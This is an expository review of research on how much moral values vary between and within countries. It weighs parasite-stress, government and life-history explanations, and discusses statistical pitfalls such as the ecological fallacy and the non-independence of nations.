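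Other errors inflate the country share, including differences in translation and in national habits of using rating scales. When Saucier and colleagues removed individual habits by rescaling each student's answers, the average share for religious devotion fell from 34 to 26 percent, though the share for moral foundations fell only from 12 to 11. The moral foundations questionnaire also includes an item on whether being good at maths is relevant to judging right and wrong, meant to catch people who aren't paying attention. Country accounted for 18 percent of the variance in the answers to this item, more than for the average moral item, and national differences in morality seem unlikely to explain that.

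Schwartz accepts that values vary much more within countries than between them, and concludes that researchers have defined culture wrongly. *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture in Light of Empirical Findings* places culture outside individual minds, in the values that a society's institutions express and reward. Schools, courts and workplaces put similar pressures on everyone, but people respond differently because of their temperament, experience and position. A national average can therefore reveal these shared pressures even if few citizens hold the average view.

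The student survey gives this idea some support. Its six items on tightness all began "In this country", so compatriots were describing the same society. Yet country accounted for only 7 percent of the variance in their answers. If a country has one level of tightness, most of the remaining 93 percent must come from differences in what people notice, whom they live among and how they use the scale. Two societies can therefore differ even when the between-country share is low. Vauclair and colleagues found a link between moral attitudes and a country's average perception of what society expects, which also fits this idea.

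Schwartz's definition makes national averages worth explaining, but it doesn't make them better at predicting individuals. Supporting it also requires evidence from laws, schoolbooks or other products of institutions, because a questionnaire average alone can't show that the pressure comes from outside individuals.

Greenfield (2013), in *Sociodemographic Differences Within Countries Produce Variable Cultural Values*, starts from the same fact but draws the opposite conclusion. Greenfield argues that values adapt to conditions such as education, wealth and urban life, which vary greatly within countries. People in poor, isolated farming communities should be more collectivist, and people in rich commercial cities more individualist. A professional in Mexico City should therefore have more in common with one in London than with a Mexican subsistence farmer.

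Greenfield adds that globalisation has probably reduced the differences between countries. Most countries have become more urban, built school systems and gained access to the internet, while economic gaps within them have widened. Growing individualism may also make people in the same country less alike by encouraging them to be distinctive. American parents, for example, have given their children distinctive names for more than a century. On this view, Fischer and Schwartz would have found larger differences between countries if they had done their research decades earlier.

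Greenfield offers this as a hypothesis. The evidence for it is mainly that Hofstede treated countries as units of shared values in 1980, while researchers reported large variation within countries in 2011. That difference could equally reflect a change in what researchers chose to calculate. For a proper test, researchers would need to ask the same questions in the same countries over several decades and compare the share of variation that lies between countries. But the theory also predicts that people's economic position should be a good predictor of their values, and researchers can check this with existing surveys.

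### What economic position predicts within countries

Elbæk and colleagues asked people in 67 countries to place themselves on an eleven-step ladder, where the bottom step represented those with the least money, least education and worst jobs in their country. They had predicted that people who felt poorer would score lower on the moral measures, but mostly found the reverse. People lower on the ladder reported a stronger moral identity, gave more weight to cooperation and said they would donate more. Lower placement went with a stronger moral identity in 58 of the 67 countries.

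The relation was consistent but weak. A person one standard deviation higher on the ladder scored 0.14 standard deviations lower on moral identity, 0.08 lower on prosocial intentions and 0.07 lower on morality-as-cooperation. Position on the ladder therefore explained roughly 2 percent of the variance in moral identity and less than 1 percent in the other two. The effect on donations was larger in some places, at 0.26 in India compared with 0.08 in Sweden. These are all self-reports, and someone with little money can pledge a generous share of a hypothetical income as easily as anyone else.

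A pattern between countries may not hold within them, as the results for the moral circle show. In countries where people placed themselves higher on average, people had smaller moral circles on average, but within countries, those who placed themselves higher had very slightly larger ones.

Fischer (2021) found a similar reversal for wealth. The study used ten questions based on Schwartz's values, in two nationally representative datasets covering 64,491 people in 49 countries and 81,991 people in 58. People in richer nations put more weight on the welfare of others, but richer individuals put more weight on their own success. A rich state may relieve people of some of the insecurity that makes them put themselves first, while people who prize success may be more likely to become rich in any country. Both richer nations and richer individuals valued openness to change more.

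Fischer used the same models to test several national conditions as predictors of individuals' values. Parasite stress was not a significant predictor, contrary to earlier research comparing national averages. People in regions with a cool climate and reliable water put more weight on the welfare of others.

The result for parasites is weaker evidence against the disease theory than the tens of thousands of respondents might suggest. Each country has only one parasite score, so the test effectively rests on 49 or 58 cases, as a comparison of national averages would. The models also included national wealth and climate, which are related to disease and may account for some of the differences that parasites would otherwise predict. The result does count against the idea that a country's parasite level improves predictions about its citizens once its wealth and climate are known. It can't show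 whether people who grew up with more infections than their neighbours have different values, because both get the same national score.

Fischer reports strong effects of personal income and education, but on values that are only partly moral. Moral foundations are very weakly related to social class. In *An explanation of social conflict?*, Castilla-Estévez (2025) ran separate meta-analyses for education, income and socioeconomic status. The largest, on education, covered more than 285,000 people. Castilla-Estévez expected people of lower class to have stronger binding moral concerns, because groups facing more hardship would rely more on loyalty, authority and purity. The pooled correlations below use an older version of moral foundations theory, which has a single concern for fairness.

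| Moral concern | Education | Income | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Fairness | 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Loyalty | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Authority | −0.09 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Purity | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The largest correlation, −0.09 between education and authority, accounts for 0.8 percent of the variance. The directions of the correlations also give the hypothesis little support. People with less education have slightly stronger binding concerns, but people with lower incomes or status do not, and if anything care a little less about loyalty and authority. A separate concern, liberty, correlated more strongly with education (−0.15), but that estimate came from only two samples totaling 661 people and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

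The correlations differed between samples by much more than chance would explain, so an average near zero could hide strong correlations in particular populations. Given the spread Castilla-Estévez reports, the correlation between education and authority should be between about −0.21 and 0.03 in 95 percent of populations. Even at −0.21, education would explain only about 4 percent of the variance in authority. Castilla-Estévez also notes that the available data cover a restricted range. If the samples contain few people with very little schooling or money, the correlations will underestimate how much class matters across a whole society.

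Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared groups defined by gender, age, education and other categories on 22 variables, including moral attitudes, values and trust. They too stress how similar the groups are.

These findings count against Greenfield's explanation. If values followed economic conditions closely, and those conditions varied mainly within countries, class should predict moral concerns better than nationality does. But country accounts for about 12 percent of the variance in the moral foundations items that Saucier and colleagues used, while education accounts for less than 1 percent in the meta-analysis. The comparison favours country, because it reflects language, religious history and law together, while years of schooling are a single measure. Greenfield's theory also includes conditions that these studies did not isolate, such as whether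 people live in a city or trade with strangers. So far, though, people's economic position does not explain most of the moral differences within countries.

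## Comparing countries: disease, threat and values

Ecological and economic conditions predict a much larger share of the moral variation in comparisons of whole countries than in comparisons of richer and poorer people within them. Some of the best-known correlations between disease and values imply an R² of 40 or 50 percent, but this is a share of only the variance between countries, which is about a tenth of the variance among individuals.

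### Disease, family and religion

In *Pathogen prevalence predicts human cross-cultural variability in individualism/collectivism*, Fincher, Thornhill and colleagues (2008) were the first to test directly whether disease makes societies collectivist. They used old disease atlases and medical records to rate how common nine infections, including malaria, leprosy and tuberculosis, had been in 93 countries. They compared these ratings with four existing measures of collectivism or individualism, each covering roughly 60 to 70 countries. One measure came from attitude surveys of IBM employees and another from managers' reports of pride and loyalty within families. A third relied partly on an expert's rankings. The fourth was whether a country's main language lets speakers drop words such as "I" and "you", as Spanish does.

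Fincher and Thornhill later applied the theory to family ties and religion. Their index of family ties used five questions from the World Values Survey, such as whether parents deserve love and respect whatever their faults. They measured present-day disease by combining the healthy years of life each country loses to infection with the prevalence of diseases that people can catch from one another. They also combined family ties and religiosity into a single index of attachment to the in-group.

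| Outcome | Countries (approximate) | Size of correlation with disease | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collectivism, four measures | 60–70 | 0.63–0.73 | 40–53% |
| Strength of family ties | 70 | 0.57–0.64 | 32–41% |
| Religious belief and affiliation | 136–191 | 0.40–0.64 | 16–41% |
| Religious practice | 57–89 | 0.50–0.73 | 25–53% |
| In-group index | 65 | 0.71 | 50% |

These are large figures for social science, and differences in wealth don't fully account for them. Fincher and colleagues found that disease predicted all four measures of collectivism after they controlled for GDP per person and income inequality, and that GDP also predicted all four after they controlled for disease. In the later research, a country one standard deviation higher in disease scored 0.28 to 0.59 standard deviations higher on the outcomes, after controls for wealth or for civil liberties and the distribution of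 resources.

Some of the outcomes aren't really values. One of the five questions about family ties is whether people live with their parents, which depends partly on whether they can afford to leave. The grammatical measure is even less like a value. Most Latin American countries share a grammar because Spain colonised them, so they hardly count as separate tests of how disease affects culture.

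### Disease and binding moral concerns

Moral foundations are a better guide to morality than collectivism is. In *Regional variation in pathogen prevalence predicts endorsement of group-focused moral concerns*, Van Leeuwen, Park and colleagues proposed that disease should strengthen the binding concerns of loyalty, obedience and purity in particular, because these may help to limit infection. On this account, concerns about harm and fairness should not follow the same pattern.

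In *Pathogens are linked to human moral systems across time and space*, Atari, Reimer and colleagues (2022) tested this with answers from more than 330,000 people in 67 countries. Sample sizes were very uneven, and half of the countries supplied fewer than 440 people. The researchers used historical ratings of the same nine infections and controlled for individualism, cultural looseness and each country's cultural distance from the United States. Only 34 countries had data on all of these measures.

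The table gives the predicted rise in each moral concern for a one-point rise in the disease index. The last column converts this to an approximate R², using t² ÷ (t² + 29), where t is the coefficient divided by its standard error and 29 is the number of countries minus the five quantities the model estimates. This R² is the disease index's share of the variance that the controls don't explain, and it doesn't account for the model's grouping of countries into world regions.

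| Moral concern | Coefficient for disease | Approximate share of remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.04 | 2% |
| Fairness | −0.01 | 0% |
| Loyalty | 0.17 | 17% |
| Authority | 0.29 | 28% |
| Purity | 0.27 | 24% |

The theory predicts this pattern, which also fits the student survey in which countries differed more on items about authority and loyalty than on items about harm and fairness. The controls may hide some of the effect of disease, because parasite-stress theory treats individualism as one consequence of disease levels, but they don't include national income or the quality of government. Only three of the 34 countries (Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa) are in Africa, the continent with the most infectious disease.

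Atari and colleagues also compared 2,834 American counties by their death rates from infection. Counties with higher rates again scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity, but the standardised coefficients were only 0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.53 to 0.73 for political conservatism. A coefficient of 0.15 would account for about 2 percent of the variance in a score if disease and conservatism were unrelated. The moral scores were estimated with a model that used demographic data and voting, so the coefficient for conservatism must partly reflect how the scores were constructed.

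The researchers also looked for the link in language. Computer models can represent each word by a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. In English, words such as "virus" and "infection" were closest to words about care and purity. The pattern was broadly the same, but weaker, in Spanish, Farsi, Japanese and Hebrew. People talk about illness with words like "suffer" and "hurt", which explains the closeness to care. That closeness doesn't show that societies with more disease are kinder, and the closeness to purity is similarly weak evidence that they are more concerned with purity.

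The historical test is more relevant. Atari and colleagues found links between disease and the language of care, loyalty and purity in twentieth-century books. Authority was not among them, although it had the largest coefficient in the comparison of countries, and care had no detectable relation to disease across countries. Only loyalty and purity were linked to disease in both comparisons, so the link between disease and respect for authority may depend on other differences between countries.

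### Threat and tightness

In a study of 33 nations, Gelfand and colleagues compared tightness with a range of threats and found that tight nations had denser populations, more food deprivation and more natural disasters. Poor countries tend to suffer more from hunger and disasters, so the researchers controlled for national income to check whether poverty explained the pattern.

With only 33 nations, each correlation is imprecise. If threat and tightness correlate at 0.5 in a random sample of that size, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.72, which corresponds to an R² of 4 to 52 percent. Testing many threats also makes it more likely that at least one will correlate strongly by chance. Similar correlations across several threats are therefore better evidence than the size of any one correlation, although hunger and crowding are hardly independent.

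Threat seems less useful for predicting what people value. *Ecological Threats and Cultural Systems* finds that epidemics and natural disasters do not predict collectivism. In Atari and colleagues' models, a country's looseness predicted none of the five moral concerns after controlling for disease, individualism and cultural distance. Their measure of looseness came from a different researcher and is based on how much people's values and behaviour vary, so the result doesn't directly test the 33-nation scores. It does fit the simulation in which danger made norms strict but chance determined their content.

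### Disease or government

People who live with a lot of disease usually also have poor hospitals and unreliable courts. Hruschka and Henrich (2013), in *Institutions, Parasites and the Persistence of In-group Preferences*, tested whether weak public services explain in-group loyalty better than disease does. Such loyalty varies widely. In a study they cite, the share of people who said they would lie in court to help a friend in a hypothetical dilemma ranged from 5 percent in one country to 70 percent in another.

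Hruschka and Henrich measured services with a 1996 World Bank index of government effectiveness, which covers roads, schools, hospitals and courts. Their three measures of in-group preference were the IBM scores for collectivism, Fincher and Thornhill's index of family ties, and an index of favouritism that combines devotion to close relatives, hiring of relatives and preference for compatriots in jobs. The first two rows below show the squares of the simple correlations. The last two show how many percentage points disease and government effectiveness together add to the variation predicted by world region alone, or by region and main religion.

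| | Collectivism | In-group favouritism | Family ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 72 | 121 | 71 |
| R² for disease alone | 41% | 14% | 34% |
| R² for government effectiveness alone | 46% | 55% | 27% |
| Added by both, once region is known | 17 points | 48 points | 13 points |
| Added by both, once region and religion are known | 3 points | 22 points | 0 points |

Disease alone predicted collectivism nearly as well as government effectiveness did, and it predicted family ties better. But with world region controlled for, present-day disease no longer significantly predicted any of the three outcomes, or five others, while government effectiveness still predicted all three. A historical measure of disease did slightly better than the present-day one and still predicted family ties.

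The bottom row matters most for judging how much living conditions predict. Region and religion alone explain 69 percent of the variance in collectivism, 42 percent in favouritism and 63 percent in family ties. If we already know that a country is Protestant and European, data on its hospitals and infections add almost nothing to a prediction of its family ties. Conditions may still have an effect, because countries in the same region share diseases and institutions as well as ancestors, and the statistics can't separate the effects of these shared factors. *Parasites and politics* uses finer controls for ancestry and proximity than six broad regions.

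Government effectiveness is also a problematic predictor, because it is hardly an ecological condition and is very close to one of the outcomes, in-group favouritism. If officials hire their cousins, public services will probably suffer, so favouritism could be a cause of ineffective government rather than a result. Hruschka and Henrich tested this and found that governments in countries with stronger in-group preferences did not become less effective between 1996 and 2009. But thirteen years is a short time in the history of a state, and favouritism may have weakened these governments long before 1996.

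Their second check uses the death rates of European settlers between 1600 and 1875. The argument is that Europeans stayed in large numbers where few settlers died, and built institutions that protected property and limited rulers. They set up regimes to extract wealth where many died, and the weak institutions outlasted independence. Researchers can therefore use settler deaths to identify differences in government that present-day favouritism didn't cause. The estimated effect of government was at least as large with this method.

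The method works only if settler mortality affects today's loyalties solely through government. But settlers died largely of infectious disease, which, according to parasite-stress theory, affects loyalties directly. If that theory is right, the condition isn't met, so this check can't be used to decide between the two explanations. It is better evidence against the possibility that favouritism causes bad government.

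Defenders of parasite-stress theory can also reply that infections hold back economic growth and public services while making people favour their own group. If this is right, controlling for government hides part of the effect of disease. Hruschka and Henrich acknowledge this proposal but answer that disease should then predict in-group preferences within world regions, and it mostly doesn't. They think disease may matter instead because it determined where colonists settled and which countries inherited effective governments. On that account, a country's disease history could help predict its values even though parasites don't affect people's psychology.

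### Is the danger strangers or hardship?

Fincher and Thornhill's best reply to the explanation from hardship is that hardship doesn't explain why people would turn to their own group in particular. Outsiders can help too, and in a crisis they may have food or medicine that neighbours lack. According to parasite-stress theory, people turn to their own group because outsiders carry unfamiliar infections.

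Avoiding strangers protects against diseases that people catch from each other, such as measles and cholera, but not against those they catch only from animals, such as rabies and Lyme disease. Across countries, the prevalence of the first kind correlated at 0.40 to 0.65 with the measures of family ties and religion, while correlations for the second kind ranged from −0.17 to 0.17. A theory of general hardship doesn't obviously explain this difference, and Fincher and Thornhill regard it as strong support for their own theory.

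Their own data suggest that the prevalence of animal-transmitted diseases predicts little about values because it is only weakly related to how much people suffer from infection. It correlates at only 0.16 with the healthy years of life that countries lose to infection, compared with 0.76 for human-transmitted diseases, and so accounts for less than 3 percent of the variance in that loss. The same weak prediction would follow from any theory in which sickness, poverty or poor sanitation affects values. A fairer test would compare two groups of diseases that cause equal suffering but spread in different ways.

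It is also unclear whether strangers are central to the theory. Tybur, Inbar and colleagues compared 30 nations in *Parasite stress and pathogen avoidance relate to distinct dimensions of political ideology*. They separated traditionalism from hostility to outsiders and linked parasite stress to traditionalism. This supports the idea that local customs protect people from disease more than the idea that foreigners endanger them. The Dutch panel survey also suggests that strangers may not be central, since attitudes to immigrants changed little as worry about COVID-19 fell.

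### Disease or short lives

Another rival explanation comes from life history theory, which concerns how living things divide their resources between growth, reproduction and survival. It predicts that people who are likely to die early whatever they do will have children sooner and invest less in the distant future. Figueredo, Gladden and Black (2012) argue in *Parasite stress, ethnocentrism, and life history strategy* that this theory explains more of the evidence than parasite stress does and makes more specific predictions.

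Fincher and Thornhill had tried to rule out explanations of this kind. They predicted each country's life expectancy from its human-transmitted diseases, which explained 51 percent of the variance, and used the unexplained part as a measure of all other dangers to life. Across countries, this remainder had almost no relation to family ties or religion. But the method attributes to disease any variation in life expectancy that disease shares with other dangers. In a poor country, infection, accidents, violence and bad medical care all shorten lives together, and the method counts only the differences unrelated to infection as effects of other dangers.

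Among American states, the part of life expectancy that infection did not predict still correlated at −0.38 with religious practice and at −0.35 with the in-group index, accounting for 14 and 12 percent of the variance. States where people died younger than infection levels would predict tended to be more religious and more attached to their groups. Fincher and Thornhill had said beforehand that any such correlation would imply a cause other than parasites. They suggest that diabetes, heart disease and cancer may be responsible, since these are more common in the United States than in poorer countries.

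The anthropologists Hackman and Hruschka re-examined the American evidence using the same kind of comparison between populations. ProSocial World's *Fast Life Histories, Not Pathogens, Account For Variation In Human Cognition* (2013) reports their conclusion that the pace of life explains the differences earlier researchers had attributed to parasites, including those in interpersonal violence, child maltreatment and religious adherence.

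Neither theory predicts morality itself well. In *Moral concerns across the United States*, Van Leeuwen, Koenig and colleagues (2014) compared disease, life history, urbanisation, cognitive ability and social class as predictors of moral concerns, and concluded that none of the theories behind them explains the variation well. The results also differed from what life history theory predicts. The researchers want better measures of disease, but these are hard to get in the United States because most states have little of it.

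The American correlations also depend on the period studied. Brown, Walasek and colleagues (2023), in *Political Attitudes and Disease Threat*, found that states with more infection were more conservative in the 1960s and 1970s, but that the relation weakened from the 1980s. Among 45,000 Facebook users, regional disease rates correlated with conservatism only in people over 40. The researchers suggest that this is because older people, or their parents, grew up when infections were more common. If so, studies that use today's disease rates would underestimate the effect of disease. The same pattern could appear if older people preserve regional differences that arose for some other reason.

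### Why countries can show what individuals don't

All these theories are about individuals, but most of the evidence for them comes from comparing groups. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a relation between group averages also holds between individuals. Pollet, Tybur and colleagues, in *What Can Cross-cultural Correlations Teach Us About Human Nature?*, take their main example from the sociologist William Robinson, who in 1950 used American census data to show that states with more immigrants had higher literacy. But immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. The immigrants had probably settled in states where literacy was already high, perhaps because those states offered better jobs.

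Averages can also make a real relation look much stronger. According to Pollet and colleagues, national averages of extraversion and of openness to experience both correlate at −0.59 with the prevalence of parasites, which accounts for 35 percent of the variation between countries in each trait. Among individuals, how easily people think they catch infections correlates at −0.06 with extraversion and −0.03 with openness, which accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation in each. The gap is large, though the comparison is imperfect because feeling prone to infection isn't the same as living among parasites.

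The relation among individuals combines the relation between countries with the relation within them. If B is the between-country share of each quantity, then

r among individuals = r between countries × √(B₁ × B₂) + r within countries × √((1 − B₁) × (1 − B₂))

Suppose that average childhood infections and average loyalty correlate at 0.7 across countries (an R² of 49 percent), and that 30 percent of the variance in infections and 12 percent of the variance in loyalty lie between countries. If infections and loyalty are unrelated within countries, the correlation among all individuals is 0.7 × √(0.30 × 0.12), or 0.13, and R² is less than 2 percent. If they correlate at −0.3 within countries, the correlation among all individuals is about −0.10. People who had more infections would then tend to be slightly less loyal, even though average loyalty was higher in countries with more infections.

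The country correlation can be so much higher because averaging removes the differences among people in the same country. Fincher and Thornhill's results show the same effect when countries or states are averaged into regions. Across 65 countries, disease correlates at 0.71 with their in-group index and explains 50 percent of its variance. Across six world regions, the correlation is 0.89 and R² is 79 percent. In the United States, R² rises from 44 percent across 43 states to 79 percent across nine regions. Averaging does not change how disease affects people, and the higher figures are much less certain because they rest on only six or nine cases.

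Country correlations can still help predict national averages, but they are poor evidence that infections change individuals' attitudes. Fincher and Thornhill therefore also cite studies of individuals. People who felt more vulnerable to disease were more hostile to foreigners and more attached to their own group, and reminders of disease increased both attitudes. These studies are the right kind of evidence, but fear of infection could be part of a generally anxious or conservative outlook, and an effect that lasts for minutes in a laboratory may have little to do with the effects of lifelong exposure to parasites. Fischer's analysis of individuals' values did not support the theory either.

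A worldwide correlation can also reverse within one region. In five of six regions, countries with more disease had stronger attachment to the in-group, but within Africa the correlation was −0.31. Fincher and Thornhill suggest that disease there is so severe that family care often can't save the sick, so investing in relatives brings less benefit. Some independent evidence supports this idea. In traditional societies, mothers nurse their children longer as disease increases, up to a point, and for less time when disease is extreme. But if disease can either strengthen or weaken family loyalty, the theory makes a firm prediction only if researchers specify the turning point in advance.

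## Comparing countries after allowing for shared history and proximity

In the correlations between disease and values, every country counts as a separate test of a theory, although many countries resemble each other because they share ancestors or a border. Tonga and Tuvalu are more than 1,500 kilometres apart, but *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) traces their similar languages and customs to a Polynesian population that lived over a thousand years ago. If both countries had a lot of disease and strong duties to family, they would be two points on a graph. Yet their common ancestors might have adopted those duties once, for a reason that may have had nothing to do with disease, and passed them on to both.

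Researchers call this problem non-independence. Anthropologists also call it Galton's problem, after the statistician Francis Galton, who recognised that customs with a common source are copies of one original. Neighbours can also become alike without common ancestors, because ideas spread across borders and nearby places have similar climates and landscapes. For example, economists have attributed part of the similarity in economic development between Zambia and neighbouring Tanzania to their terrain, which is about equally rugged.

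A little arithmetic shows how much information this can cost. If the scores of n countries all correlate at ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

unrelated countries. With 20 countries and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about two. Coincidences therefore become much more likely. If half the world's countries descended from one society and half from another, and the stricter of the two ancestors happened to live in the wetter place, rainfall would predict strictness across dozens of countries today.

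### How a model allows for relatives and neighbours

An ordinary regression predicts each country's value from a condition such as disease and leaves a remainder, the part that the condition doesn't predict. It treats these remainders as unrelated, but if Sweden is more secular than its disease level predicts, Norway probably is too. A corrected model uses a proximity score for every pair of countries to estimate how similar the remainders of close pairs are.

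Claessens and colleagues use two kinds of proximity. Geographic proximity comes from the distance between capital cities, on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 100 to 200 kilometres matters as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000. Cultural ancestry is harder to measure, and they use language as a stand-in. They place all the world's languages on a single family tree and score each pair by how recently the two split:

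proximity of two languages = (height of the whole tree − height of their latest common ancestor) ÷ height of the whole tree

An ancestor's height is the number of branchings between it and its most distant living descendant. If the tree is 20 branchings high and two languages' most recent common ancestor is at height 5, their proximity is (20 − 5) ÷ 20, or 0.75. Languages whose only common ancestor is the root score 0. For two countries, the model averages the proximity of every pairing of their languages, weighted by the share of each population that speaks them. If everyone in one country speaks the first of these languages, while 60 percent of people in the other speak the second and the rest speak an unrelated language, the countries' proximity is 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45.

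With these scores, two closely related countries with the same disease level and the same values add little more evidence than one of them would alone. Related neighbours that differ in disease are more informative because they have so much else in common. If their values differ in the direction the theory predicts, shared history is a less likely explanation.

### Disease correlations after correction

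In *Parasites and politics*, Bromham and colleagues applied this kind of correction to published correlations between disease and culture, using data on up to 50 countries. They used two measures of disease, its present burden and historical ratings of nine infections. Before correction, both measures correlated with seven of the eight traits examined, all except the importance people place on a partner's looks.

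The table converts four of their results into an approximate R², using the same formula as for the moral foundations, t² ÷ (t² + degrees of freedom). The figures after correction are shares of the variance that ancestry and proximity don't explain.

| Outcome | Present disease, before → after correction | Historical disease, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Traditionalism | 34% → 30% | 47% → 46% |
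| Collectivism | 39% → 22% | 47% → 12% |
| Authoritarianism | 38% → 14% | 41% → 8% |
| Democracy | 52% → 34% | 34% → 0% |

The most important change is to collectivism, because its correlation with historical disease is the best known in this literature. Allowing for shared history and proximity removes about three quarters of its R². The R² for traditionalism hardly changes, although that result comes from only 28 countries. For religiosity, the R² for present disease falls from 42 to 33 percent.

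The figures for authoritarianism are less trustworthy than the others. The correction improved the model's fit for every other trait but worsened it for authoritarianism, so the assumed pattern of resemblance between countries didn't suit this trait. After correction, present disease still predicts democracy but historical disease doesn't, as one would expect if democratic governments reduce disease by spending on clinics and clean water.

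The choice of language also affects these results. Bromham and colleagues gave each country one main language, and for many former colonies they chose the colonisers' language. That is reasonable for political institutions, which colonisers often brought with them, but less reasonable for family customs that are older than the colony.

The surviving correlations could still be by-products of one another. Authoritarian attitudes and weak democracy both correlate with traditionalism, and after the researchers controlled for traditionalism, a country's present disease level did not help predict either one. They then tried to predict the three remaining outcomes, traditionalism, religiosity and collectivism, from other features of each country, including its wildlife. Bird and mammal species predicted traditionalism better than parasites did.

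With those species in the model, disease added practically nothing to the prediction of traditionalism. For collectivism, historical disease improved the model by 3.80, just short of the 3.84 needed for statistical significance. Missing the threshold by this little doesn't refute the theory, particularly with so few countries. Present disease improved the prediction of religiosity, but not once the researchers also included population size and the length of the growing season.

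Species counts may also have an unfair advantage over parasite counts as predictors. Ecologists probably know the number of bird species in a country more accurately than the number of parasite species, and many human diseases come from birds and mammals. Bird counts could therefore predict a cultural outcome better than parasite counts even if parasites were the cause. Bromham and colleagues accept that parasites may affect culture, but they argue that comparisons between countries give no particular reason to choose parasites over latitude, climate or wildlife.

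Such correlations are easy to find between unrelated things. Across 25 countries, beards are more common where there is more disease, and some researchers have suggested that a beard advertises a man's quality in places with many pathogens. But *Cross-cultural correlations must be interpreted with caution* shows that beards are also correlated with population size, alcohol consumption, and the number of nurses and midwives. The statistical evidence linking beards to midwives is as good as the evidence linking them to disease, though midwives are not a plausible cause of beards. Parasite stress is also correlated with cheese consumption and with medals at the last summer Olympics, and belief in the devil, which other researchers have attributed to pathogens, is correlated with fatal traffic accidents.

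Mapping the data is a simple way to check whether shared history or proximity might explain a correlation. For example, languages that use one word for both hand and finger are more likely to be endangered than languages with separate words. On a map of 593 languages, many of those with a single word are in North America and Australia, where colonial governments suppressed indigenous languages, so the vocabulary presumably doesn't cause the endangerment.

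Bromham and Yaxley (2023), in *Neighbours and relatives*, caution that a theory may still be true even if proximity or ancestry can explain the correlation it predicts. Disease, for example, may have shaped the values of whole regions. But neighbouring countries would resemble each other even if disease had no effect on values, so a correlation supports the theory only if it is stronger than that resemblance alone would produce.

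### How often uncorrected studies mislead

Claessens and colleagues asked how often the problem with the parasite research also occurs in research on economic development and values. They first estimated how much of the variation between countries follows proximity or ancestry, because the problem could be safely ignored if very little did.

Language ancestry accounted for roughly 50 percent of the variation between countries in traditional versus secular values, and 80 percent in survival versus self-expression values, both measured by the World Values Survey. There was also strong evidence that ancestry matters for individualism and the tightness of social norms. Geographic proximity clearly mattered for traditional values but not for tightness, and the evidence was unclear for individualism and survival values.

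These figures are much higher than the 16 to 20 percent that Wormley and colleagues attribute to ecological conditions. But related countries may also have similar conditions, so the figures don't measure the effect of a separate cause. Knowing which countries a country is related to would still usually help someone guess its values.

Researchers seldom account for shared history and proximity when they compare countries. Claessens and colleagues reviewed 50 highly cited articles that compared values across countries, and only 8 percent contained at least one analysis that tried to correct for non-independence. Among articles on economic development, the figure was 42 percent. Articles on values in more prestigious journals were less likely to attempt a correction, and there was no sign that corrections became more common over time.

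To find out how often this neglect produces false correlations, the researchers simulated data for 236 nations. They gave each nation scores on two traits that had no effect on each other, but made nations resemble either their neighbours or their linguistic relatives. They then tested whether the traits were correlated. If the analysis works properly, a correlation should appear by chance in about 5 percent of such datasets. The table shows the false positive rates when 80 percent of the variation in both traits came from proximity or from ancestry.

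| Correction | Nations resemble neighbours | Nations resemble linguistic relatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 36% |
| Latitude or longitude | over 50% | little change |
| Language family | over 50% | 32% |
| Continent | 35% | little change |
| Average of the predictor within 2,000 km | 6% | little change |
| Model using distances | 23% | false positives remain |
| Model using language ancestry | false positives remain | no more than chance |

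The 77 percent is a worst case and probably overstates the danger for research on values. Apart from traditionalism, the values that Claessens and colleagues examined follow ancestry more clearly than geography, so the 36 percent fits them better, though it is still about seven times what the rate should be.

The most common way to allow for shared history and proximity is to control for continent, but this works badly because some countries within a continent are more closely related than others. The problem affects some of the evidence on both sides of the argument over disease. Hruschka and Henrich found that government effectiveness predicts in-group preferences and that present-day disease mostly doesn't, but they compared countries within six broad world regions. Controlling for regions that large could leave false positives for government effectiveness as well as for disease.

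The correction using the average within 2,000 kilometres removes nearly all the false positives in the first column, but it also misses real effects. When Claessens and colleagues simulated a true correlation of 0.3, the model using distances had at least an 80 percent chance of finding it, and this correction had less. A model with both distances and language ancestry did about as well in each column as the better of the models using only one of them.

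Claessens and colleagues then used these models to reanalyse 12 published correlations, six on economic development and six on values. They chose the 12, all of which had been statistically significant, before running any corrected model. After correction, the 95 percent intervals included zero for four of the six correlations on development and two of the six on values.

Some of the analyses covered only 28 countries, and an interval from so few can include both zero and a substantial effect. An interval that includes zero therefore doesn't show that there was no correlation. The researchers also reanalysed only the simplest version of each result, usually a correlation without other controls, and they say they can't reject the original claims on this basis.

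The size of the correlations matters more for prediction than whether they passed the test. They tended to shrink, sometimes by half, and halving a correlation cuts R² by three quarters. Claessens and colleagues also cite a replication of 25 analyses in which economists had linked modern outcomes to historical characteristics of nations. More than half of those relations weakened once the researchers controlled for proximity.

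### When the correction does harm

*Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) argues against correcting for shared history and proximity by default. Its simulations show that a correction can remove a bias, introduce a new one, make the estimate more precise, make it less precise, or change nothing, depending on why countries resemble each other.

Controlling for language could make the correlation between disease and values too small. Hruschka and Henrich suggest that disease affected values by determining where Europeans settled. If so, the settlers brought both their languages and their institutions, and people in former colonies with little disease would speak English or another European language and have similar values. A model that controls for language would then attribute to ancestry an effect that began with disease.

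Measurement error can produce the same distortion. In a hypothetical disease index, 90 percent of the variance is real and 10 percent is error, and 80 of those 90 points are differences between regions. Controlling for region removes the 80 points but keeps most of the error. About half of the remaining variance is then error, so the estimated effect of disease will be roughly half its true size. This is a serious concern for conditions like disease and rainfall, which differ mainly between regions.

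Whether to correct for ancestry therefore depends on how it is related to disease and values. If ancestry affects both, leaving it out creates a false correlation between them. But if disease affects values partly through ancestry, correcting for ancestry hides part of that effect. The data alone usually can't show which is the case.

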